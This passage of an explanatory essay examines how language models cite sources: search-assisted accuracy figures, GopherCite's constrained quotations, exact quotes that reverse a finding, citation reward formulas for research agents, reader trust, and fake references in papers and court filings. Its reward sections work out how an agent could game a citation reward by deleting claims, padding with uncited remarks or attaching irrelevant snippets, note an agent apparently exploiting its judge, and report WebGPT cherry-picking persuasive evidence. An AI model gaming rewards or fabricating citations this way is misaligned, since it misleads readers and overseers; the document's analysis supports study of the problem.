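| Medical guidelines | 74% | 49% | 86% | 29% |
| Research questions | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Legal cases | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Code | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |

Search helped a lot with medicine and research. The person with migraines would still get many unsupported claims, but far fewer than from a model answering from memory. In law, search helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, and for code it was the other way around. The two small increases could be due to chance.

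In the medical figures, a true statement counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong, so the 86% figure for Claude without search doesn't mean that 86% of its medical statements were false. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and a document that contains it.

Fan and colleagues found that, for research questions, search eliminated most bad references but left much of the unsupported content. With search, bad references fell from 39% to 7% for Claude and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content fell from 84% to 30% for Claude but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2.

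The difference between the models may partly reflect what they cited. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and these are mostly PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages. A model can therefore get a better score by choosing sources that are easier to open, even if a specialist would prefer the papers.

Longer conversations also made citations worse. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation, so starting a new conversation after finding a bad reference may help.

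Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The judge's decisions about content matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, compared with 93% agreement between the two annotators.

### Copying a passage exactly

Since search leaves so many claims unsupported, readers benefit from seeing the exact words that are supposed to support each one. A program can check that a quotation is exact by searching the source for the same string of characters, which requires no judgment and takes almost no time.

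The program has to ignore some differences between the quotation and the source. If a PDF splits "magnesium" across two lines, the extracted text contains "magne-" and "sium", and a strict comparison would reject an accurate quotation. But a check that ignores all punctuation would treat "a change of -2 attacks per month" and "a change of 2 attacks per month" as identical.

Software can also prevent inexact quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The system sent each question to Google Search and gave the model text from the results. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation in a fixed format. Once the model began the quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued a passage from the page exactly. Without this constraint,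 the model quoted exactly about 75% of the time after brief training.

GopherCite wrote the claim first and the quotation second:

p(claim, quotation | question, pages) = p(claim | question, pages) × p(quotation | claim, question, pages)

The model therefore chose the quotation to fit a claim it had already made. The pages were in its context when it wrote the claim, so it may well have used them, but Menick and colleagues don't try to guarantee that it did.

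Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. In one early comparison, exact quotation alone did little to ensure that answers met both criteria. Before any special training, the model answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its answers with constrained quotations met both criteria only 21% of the time, compared with 42% when software instead picked the sentences on the page most similar to the model's finished answer.

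The final system did much better, meeting both criteria on 80% of 115 questions from Natural Questions and 67% of 121 from the Reddit forum. Much of the gain came from writing many answers and keeping the one that a second model, trained on human ratings, scored highest. On Natural Questions, keeping the best of 64 answers instead of the first raised the share that met both criteria from 50% to 80%.

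GopherCite replied "I don't know" if even the best answer fell below a cutoff on these same scores. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to more than 90% on Natural Questions and more than 80% on the Reddit questions.

GopherCite's supported answers were often false on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

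### Quotations from supplied documents

Anthropic's citation feature rules out copying errors because a program copies the quotation from the document. For a plain text document containing "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a citation for the color of the grass gives a start position of 0 and an end position of 20. Counting starts at zero and the end position isn't included, so this covers the first sentence and the space after it.

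Citations to PDFs are less precise because they give page numbers instead of character positions. The feature can't cite a scanned document that has no extractable text.

The model can also leave a statement uncited. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations. It also tells developers who are extracting data to check that each value has a citation, because the feature doesn't guarantee one.

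Anthropic's launch announcement for the feature quotes Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and uses Claude in its legal assistant, CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters had first built its own citation system and found it hard to maintain.

People who use an ordinary chatbot can get part of the benefit through the prompt. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends two methods. In the first, for documents of more than 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words), the model extracts word-for-word quotations and bases its answer only on those, and it must say so if it finds none. In the second, the model drafts the text, looks for a quotation to support each claim, and removes any claim without one.

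Having the model extract quotations before it answers comes closest to guaranteeing that it will use them. But the guide doesn't report any measurements, and a prompt can't guarantee that the model will copy the text exactly. An older guide, Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, warned that Claude was more likely to invent quotations when the document was shorter than 300 words. Many medical abstracts are that short, though the warning concerns older models.

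### When an exact quotation misleads

Suppose one of the five abstracts contains this sentence:

"We found no evidence that magnesium reduced the frequency of migraine attacks in adults."

A model tells a person with migraines that magnesium works and quotes "magnesium reduced the frequency of migraine attacks in adults" from a source. A program finds these exact words in the source and accepts the quotation, but the model has reversed the finding by leaving out the words just before them, "no evidence that". GopherCite's constraint would allow this too, because it prevents the model from skipping words inside a quotation but not from starting the quotation partway through a sentence.

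A system that quotes only whole sentences would avoid this mistake. It could still fail with this passage:

"An early study without a placebo group reached a hopeful conclusion. Magnesium made attacks rarer. Our larger trial did not confirm this."

The second sentence is complete and exact, but it states the view that the paper goes on to reject. The reader needs the sentences on either side to see that.

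The legal study by Magesh and colleagues includes a similar case. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized "participants' full intellectual property protection" for things they made in an online game. Those words appear in the court's opinion, so a string check would have accepted the quotation. But the court was describing what the game's maker had announced, and did not take that position itself.

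Text copied exactly from a source can also be irrelevant. In one example from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a repair program replaced an unsupported claim about ambiance with an accurate sentence about the menu, taken from the source.

A successful match shows that the quoted characters occur in this order in this copy of the document. If the copy is genuine, the passage exists. The match doesn't show that the passage is true, that it supports the claim, or that the model used it. A very short match shows even less, since a phrase like "in adults" probably appears in thousands of abstracts. A failed match means that the model changed the words, the software extracted the text badly, or the passage isn't there.

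Some true claims have no passage to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which could only be supported by listing every president's occupations. They also point out that a quotation can be accurate but cherry-picked, for instance when it comes from a study that several others failed to replicate. The person with migraines could get an exact, complete and relevant sentence from the one positive trial and never learn of the other trials.

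The programmer has the same difficulty with the claim that nothing in the project calls `retry_request`. The agent can't quote a line of code that proves this, so it has to show its search and the empty result.

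## Training models to cite

Developers can also train the model itself to cite better. The idea first became popular as a way to help the people who grade a model's answers.

Suppose a rater with no medical training has to choose between two fluent answers about magnesium and migraine, one of which is wrong. The rater could research the question, which might take hours, or pick the answer that sounds better. If training rewards answers picked for how they sound, the model learns to sound good. Showing the evidence next to each answer makes the job easier, because the rater only has to decide whether a passage supports a sentence.

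### WebGPT and the human grader

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to cite web pages it found with a text-only browser. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It then wrote a command, such as one to search Bing, follow a link or quote a passage. Quoting saved the exact passage as a reference. When the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved references.

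The training had four parts:

1. People answered questions using the same browser, and the model learned to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations.
2. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, with the references in view.
3. A second model learned from these comparisons to score answers.
4. The final system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

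p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An advantage of one point therefore means a 73% chance.

Raters preferred the system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the references for the Reddit comparison to make it fairer. These preferences don't measure how often the answers were accurate. The researchers didn't directly test whether the system hallucinated less than GPT-3 on the Reddit questions, because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the system's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

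A rater who sees only the references the model chose can't tell what it left out. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for picking evidence that raters will find convincing, even if that selection misrepresents the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

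To discourage this kind of cherry-picking, Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

### A citation reward, term by term

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so newer systems often use a language model as the grader. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research agent with 8 billion parameters, first released in November 2025. The agent learned first from about 16,000 examples, mostly written by GPT-5, and then from reinforcement learning. Its main reward comes from rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a particular question. It also gets a separate reward for its citations.

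Each snippet of text that a search returns has an identifier, which the agent uses to cite it. The citation reward splits the answer into claims and measures three things:

- **Validity (V)** is the share of the cited identifiers that match a snippet the search returned. It is 0 if the answer cites nothing.
- **Support (r)** is 1 if the snippets cited for a claim fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The claim gets 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
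- **Relevance (p)** is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. Claims without a citation get 1.

The reward combines support and relevance into a score for each claim, F, and then averages these scores:

F = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0

citation reward = 0.6 × average F + 0.4 × V

For example, the agent might give the person with migraines this answer:

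| Claim | Citation | r | p | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults taking magnesium had fewer attacks than adults taking a placebo. | Snippet 1, which reports this | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnesium made attacks rarer and shorter. | Snippet 2, which covers only how often attacks occur | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The trials used 600 mg a day. | Snippet 9, which no search returned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The most common side effect is diarrhea. | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

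The average F is 0.42, and two of the three identifiers are valid:

0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.52

The easiest way to raise this score is to delete the last three claims. The remaining claim is fully supported and has a valid citation, so the reward rises to 1, but the reader learns much less from the answer.

The agent can also raise its reward by padding the answer. Suppose it keeps all four claims and adds four remarks that the judge marks as needing no citation, such as "It is worth discussing supplements with a doctor." Each remark gets an F of 1, which raises the average to 0.71 and the reward to 0.69. An answer made up entirely of such remarks, with no citations, would get 0.6, which is still more than the original answer got for trying to answer the question.

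The formula also gives the agent no reason to leave out a bad citation. A claim that needs a citation gets the minimum F of 0 without one, so attaching any snippet from the search results can't lower the score and may raise it if the judge is lenient. This could encourage post-rationalization.

The rubrics make some of these tricks less effective, since an answer with one claim will fail most of the criteria. Shao and colleagues also update the rubrics during training by having a language model compare several answers to the same question and write new criteria that distinguish good answers from bad ones. Some of these criteria penalize tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation precision.

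### How much should citations count?

If citations count for too little, the agent can afford to get them wrong. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained another agent with 8 billion parameters and published the weights of its rewards:

total reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searches

The format reward checks that the output has the expected parts, and the search reward increases with the number of tool calls, up to six.

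The citation reward is adapted from DR Tulu's, with a stricter version of V. It discounts very short cited fragments, and 30% of it depends on how many different snippets the answer cites (up to six) and how evenly the citations are spread. Under this formula, the answer with one claim would get about 0.9 instead of 1. But the number and spread of citations can change the total reward by at most 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, so the rubric does much more to discourage short answers.

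Because the rubric has a large weight, the agent can also gain reward by adding a correct fact with a bad citation. Suppose an answer has ten perfectly cited claims but misses one of seven equally weighted criteria. The agent remembers the missing fact from its training, adds it, and cites an irrelevant snippet. The rubric reward adds 0.5 × 1/7 = 0.071 to the total. The average F falls from 1 to 10/11, which lowers the total by 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/11 = 0.011, so the gain is more than six times the loss.

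The judge's instructions are also lenient, since they define "fully supported" as the snippet supporting most of the information in a statement. A sentence that describes a trial correctly but gets the dose wrong could therefore receive full marks.

Both agents cited much better after reinforcement learning. The table gives their results on a set of questions about scientific literature. The last column shows how well the answers met the test's criteria for content.

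| Agent | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, before reinforcement learning | 65% | 52% | 81% |
| DR Tulu, step 1,000 | 91% | 76% | 85% |
| DR Tulu, step 1,900 | 89% | 74% | 90% |
| DR Tulu, final version | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepRubric, before reinforcement learning | 84% | 61% | 78% |
| DeepRubric, final version | 92% | 72% | 86% |

It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the citation rewards. Shao and colleagues tested their citation reward by training two copies of the agent from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without. Across four benchmarks, the copy with the reward averaged 60.6 and the other 61.2. But both had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the test shows only that keeping it for longer didn't help.

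In the main run, the researchers switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. This suggests the agent needed the reward to keep citing well, though the researchers did not do a second run without it for comparison.

From step 1,000 to the final version, the content score rose by almost eight points while citation recall fell by more than four. The agent may have been adding material faster than it could support it, as the calculation above would predict. But the test has only 100 questions, so some of the change could be noise.

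Zhu and colleagues kept the citation reward the same in all their ablations and changed only the rubrics. Their usual method is to collect documents about a topic, then write both the question and its rubric from them. After 75 training steps, this gave an average score of 67.1 on three benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone and 63.3 for rubrics based on a search for the question. The rubrics mattered, but the experiment doesn't show what the citation reward contributed.

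### Rewards for finding the right paper

Some rewards compare the citation with a known answer instead of relying on a language model's judgment. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the citations from passages of computer science papers and trained a small model to find the missing paper for each passage. The model could choose among five actions, such as searching a scholarly database or reading a paper. It got a reward of 1 for selecting the cited paper and 0 for anything else.

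After training on just 350 passages, accuracy on 299 new ones rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching:

accuracy = share of targets found × share of found targets selected

- before training: 58.6% × 84.2% = 49.4%
- after training: 68.1% × 87.7% = 59.8%

In one case, a passage stated that a "single direction" inside a language model controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The untrained model ended up searching for the psychology and neuroscience of decision making. The trained model kept the passage's distinctive words in its search and found the paper immediately.

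Accuracy also rose from 43% to 54% on biomedical passages, although the training included none. Larger models could still do better without this training. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got 72% on the computer science passages.

Choi and colleagues also tried a bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in the search results, even if the model didn't select it. With the same 350 passages, accuracy reached only 52%. With 1,000 passages, the results were about the same with and without the bonus. So rewarding an intermediate step didn't help, at least with a bonus of this size.

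The author's choice is an imperfect standard for a good citation. The researchers checked 100 of the passages and found that the cited paper directly supported the statement in 68 of them and only provided background in another 20. For 15 passages, a different paper could reasonably have been cited, but a model that chose it would have received no reward. A wrong selection and no selection also both score 0, so the model may as well guess, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

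### Rewarding mere existence

The model that Choi and colleagues trained can't invent a paper, because it can select only from search results. A student project at Stanford tested whether a reward could achieve something similar without search. In Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a program looked up each of its references in two scholarly databases. The reward was:

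R = (real references − 2 × fake references) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references got −1.

The model trained on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and then answered 40 other medical questions four times each. The share of nonexistent references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. An average answer still had seven or eight references, but the number of real ones rose from about one to almost two.

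Goyal found little sign of gaming. The model didn't repeat a few safe references, and it didn't raise its score by citing less. It improved on 30 of the 40 questions. But the result comes from a single training run, and Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, so the 76.7% share of fakes is probably slightly optimistic. With more training, the share rose again, to 79.7%.

The formula shows another problem. If v is the share of references that are real, and every sentence has a citation, the reward is:

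R = v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2

This exceeds −1 only if more than a third of the references are real. The trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by giving no references. Goyal had chosen −1 to prevent that. The model presumably never learned to abstain because training can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time, and it almost always gave references.

This model would also have served most readers better by abstaining. The person with migraines gains little from a list in which three quarters of the papers don't exist.

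Some of the real references were also poor choices. The model learned to cite the landmark trials on an oncology question, but on a niche question it tended to cite famous papers about other topics. Both counted as successes because the reward depended only on whether the papers existed.

### Will better rewards solve the problem?

The rewards cover the four questions about a citation unevenly:

| What the reward grades | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did the model use it? | Is the claim true? |
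|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference, with references shown | Yes, because software copies the quotation | Raters judge this | Not measured | Raters judge from the references shown |
| Citation quality, with a model as judge | Yes | The judge decides | Not measured | Only the rubric may test this |
| Choice of the author's paper | Yes, because the model picks from search results | Usually, if the author cited well | Not measured | Not measured |
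| Existence | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The best evidence that rewards improve citation is the improvement in DR Tulu and DeepRubric. The benchmark used a different judge from those in training, so the agents probably didn't just learn to score well with one judge. DR Tulu also scored higher than OpenAI's much larger deep research agent, which had a citation precision of 77% and a recall of 43%. That comparison is rough, because OpenAI's agent cited whole web pages and DR Tulu cited short snippets.

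Rubrics can also catch some false claims that a citation reward would miss. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each. Their rubrics scored the original above the altered version in 94% of cases, compared with 87% for rubrics based on a search for the question. This depends on the documents behind the rubric being right, so a rubric based on a retracted trial could still reward a false claim.

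But a higher reward doesn't always mean a better agent. Shao and colleagues found that a version of DR Tulu without the initial training on examples earned the highest reward during reinforcement learning but did much worse on the benchmarks. This may be because it learned to exploit the judge. Gao and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they selected answers by a judge's score.

Goyal's experiment suggests another limit of rewards. They can make a model more likely to produce a reference it knows, but they can't teach it about papers it has never seen unless the training supplies them. Search removes that limit, which may be why the agents with search improved so much more. Better rewards therefore seem a promising way to improve how well citations support claims, provided the model can search and the judge is good.

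These rewards are less promising for citation faithfulness because they all grade the finished answer or the paper selected. An agent that read the magnesium trial and one that remembered the result would earn the same reward for the same sentence and citation. Developers could instead change a passage during training and reward the agent for changing its answer to match. That would require extra runs in a process that already took 70 days for DR Tulu. It could also teach the agent to repeat obvious errors in a source, unless the reward favored reporting the conflict.

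## Who checks the citations, and who believes them

Even the best-trained agents sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims. The usual reason for showing citations anyway is that readers can check them, but this helps only if readers do check, or at least trust an answer less when its citations are bad.

Some readers check citations as a side effect of their work. The programmer has to open `net/transport.py` to change the retry code, and will notice if `send_with_backoff` isn't there. But the person with migraines can buy magnesium without opening any of the cited studies.

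### How often readers look

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust with 303 online participants. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions.

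Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. This probably overstates how often they read a source, because a "check" only meant hovering over a citation to see its web address. They earned two dollars and had little at stake, so someone deciding whether to take a supplement might check more often.

Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. They estimate that a relevant citation added 0.39 points and a random one 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. With fewer than 900 ratings in the random group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

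Participants who checked a citation gave lower ratings, perhaps because people check when they are already suspicious. Those who checked a random citation trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citation, and they didn't rate the chatbot's next answers any lower. Finding an irrelevant source apparently did little to make them more careful.

According to *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a large preregistered experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found that citations can raise trust even when they are incorrect.

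For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website that showed users answers from two anonymous models with web search and asked them to pick the better one. Over seven weeks they collected 12,652 votes, and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

They analyzed the votes with the same kind of formula that Nakano and colleagues used for WebGPT, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that one beats the other. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation, on the study's standardized scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%. Users therefore favored answers with irrelevant citations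 almost as much as answers with supporting ones. This is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

Specialists seem to be more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website for scientific questions, whose users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of its comparisons, from 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar increase in the variety of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. The researchers could open the sources, but their votes don't show whether they did. They might also have recognized an out-of-place reference from the authors' names, which most non-specialists couldn't do.

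A chatbot's answer also usually has only one reader. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of checking the citations, the chance that at least one does is 10% for a private answer and 96% for a document with 30 readers. By that reasoning, published papers should do much better, since co-authors, reviewers and editors read them before publication.

### Fake references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* shows that many fake references get past all these readers. The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three servers for preprints (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. The method had four steps:

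1. A program searched two large scholarly indexes for the title of each reference and found 95.1% of them.
2. A language model removed websites and other non-academic sources, and repaired titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The program searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. It accepted a title if it found a matching record or several papers that cited the same work.
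4. The researchers compared the share that was still unmatched with the share before the spread of language models.

Some real references never match, for example those from obscure journals. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers attribute the excess to language models, so they can estimate the number of fakes without deciding whether any particular reference is fake.

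By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025 assumes that the trend continued after August, when the data end. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, so the estimate also depends heavily on that 10% sample.

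The link to language models is plausible because fields with more signs of AI writing had more of these references (a correlation of 0.44). The true number of bad references is probably higher, because a real title with invented authors would pass the check.

The researchers also examined 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these submissions were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But 78.8% of all nonexistent references were in papers that the moderators accepted. Moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these submissions for other reasons.

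Journals didn't catch many either. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Journals may do somewhat better than this suggests, because a preprint rejected for its fake references would have no published version to trace. Some of the unmatched references may also have been real, and a journal would have no reason to remove those.

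Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of fake references. Co-authors may be catching some of the fakes, or larger teams may rely less on AI for their references.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three major 2024 and 2025 conferences in computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. A program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one cited title it couldn't match, and the researchers checked the suspicious references by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they couldn't find the work, or if the reference got at least two key details of the closest match wrong.

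The number of affected papers detected rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, partly because the program mainly checked references to the field's own conferences and to arXiv. Computing education shows a similar rise from a lower level. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 hallucinated references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in the next year's.

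Reviewers can easily miss these references. In two thirds of the affected linguistics papers, the program flagged only one or two references, and the average paper had about 42. If one of 42 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12% chance of finding it. Sakai and colleagues also warn against penalizing authors automatically, because an author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

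### Courts and official reports

In court, the opposing lawyer has a good reason to check citations. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side usually isn't enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

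The database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of this year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline and doesn't think there are many cases overall.

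That may be right, but the database can't show how often lawyers file fake citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that we see only the cases where someone was caught and the court reported it. Part of the decline could also come from a shift to errors that are harder to catch, such as citing a real case for something it doesn't say.

Official and consultancy reports often have neither peer reviewers nor an opponent looking for mistakes. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, covers a consultancy report on AI that contained AI hallucinations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* refers to a prominent US government report on children's health whose fake citations officials played down. The researchers expect such errors to be more common in government reports and legal filings than in science, but their data cover only scientific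 papers.

### When the reader is a model

Models also read citations, for example when one agent passes a report to another. Models should treat an unverified citation as weak evidence, but two benchmarks suggest that they often don't.

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, built FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims. They gave models each claim both alone and with a made-up attribution, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." They picked the source at random or matched it to the claim's topic. The table gives the share of responses that a judge, GPT-4.1, labeled as hallucinated.

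| Model | No citation | Random source | Matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |

The judge had no web access, so the researchers told it to assess the claim when it couldn't verify the citation. The citation sometimes affected its judgment anyway, and it labeled one response as hallucinated because the citation was implausible. This could have inflated the results, especially for random sources. The judge was also right only 75% of the time on a separate hallucination test.

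FalseCite contains only false claims. AuthorityBench, the benchmark in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. It has 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The judge, Qwen3-8B, was given the truth or falsity of each claim and labeled each response as a hallucination or not. When a response to a true claim is labeled a hallucination, the researchers take this to mean that the tested model denied a correct fact.

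A fabricated citation raised the hallucination rate on true claims in all seven models. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24% of true claims with a fabricated citation and on 42% of false claims with no citation, which contradicts the researchers' statement that a true claim with a fabricated citation is the worst combination for every model.

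On false claims, fabricated citations raised the rate by up to 4.6 points in Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models, and made almost no difference in DeepSeek. They lowered it by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those three models also had the largest increases on true claims. A simple explanation is that an unfamiliar citation makes them more likely to reject the whole statement, which improves their accuracy on false statements but reduces it on true ones. In these models, the problem looks more like suspicion than the deference to authority the researchers describe. The journal's prestige also made no consistent difference, which would be odd if the models were deferring to authority.

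Some suspicion would be reasonable, since half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. For example, a model could reasonably object that a law journal is an unlikely source for a fact about a pop group. A yes-or-no label can't distinguish that objection from a denial of the fact, or from a response that accepts the fact and invents details about the cited paper.

The two benchmarks had opposite results for OpenAI's small models. Fabricated citations made GPT-4o mini much worse on false claims in one benchmark, but made the newer GPT 5.4 mini better in the other. Newer models may be less easily misled by such citations, but the benchmarks also used different judges and prompts.

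Citations can also sway models that grade other models' answers. Hou and colleagues gave four open models pairs of answers that researchers had judged on SciArena, and had the models choose between them without access to the sources. The models favored answers with more varied citations by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers. Training on such models' choices could therefore reward varied citations whether or not they support the answer.

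### Can programs do the checking?

If readers rarely check citations and reviewers miss fake ones, software could do the checking. Looking up whether a source exists is already easy. Hicks describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that finds the court case a citation points to. Developers can use another version to check every citation in a document against more than 18 million in the project's database.

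Dealing with false alarms takes the most work. Sakai and colleagues had to go through 2,950 flagged papers to find 295 with a fake reference. If they had checked only papers with at least four flagged references, they would have gone through 77 but found only 59 of the 295.

The other questions about a citation are harder to automate:

| Question | What a program can do | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
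| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a database | Almost anyone |
| Does it support the claim? | Have a model compare them, with some errors | Anyone with the full text |
| Did the model use it? | Change the source and run the model again | Someone with access to the system |
| Is the claim true? | Flag some bad sources, such as retracted papers | Anyone with a database of such sources |

Lawyers have long used citators to help with the last question. These programs track whether later decisions have overturned or weakened a case. The established ones require a paid subscription, though the Free Law Project is building a free one. Hicks recommends reading each case carefully to check that it supports the point it's cited for. She also describes AI-written briefs that drop a strong argument or concede a point unnecessarily, mistakes that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case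 is likely to notice.

Developers are well placed to check citations, because a model can then correct its answer before anyone sees it, as Rao and colleagues showed with dead links. Authors can check next. In late May 2026, according to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring court filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. This puts the work on the people who chose the citations instead of on court staff. Journals and preprint servers could run the same lookup on every submission. Leaving it to readers is the least efficient option, since they would all have to repeat the same search.

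Looking up a citation exposes a fake only if the database has no entry for it. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the fake decisions to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, imported the fake decision's full text and added links to the citations in it, then removed the text within days. In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. The paper's own method would accept such a title if enough papers had cited it.

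Removing fake references could also make the remaining errors harder to notice, since a reader who can't find a paper at least knows that something is wrong.
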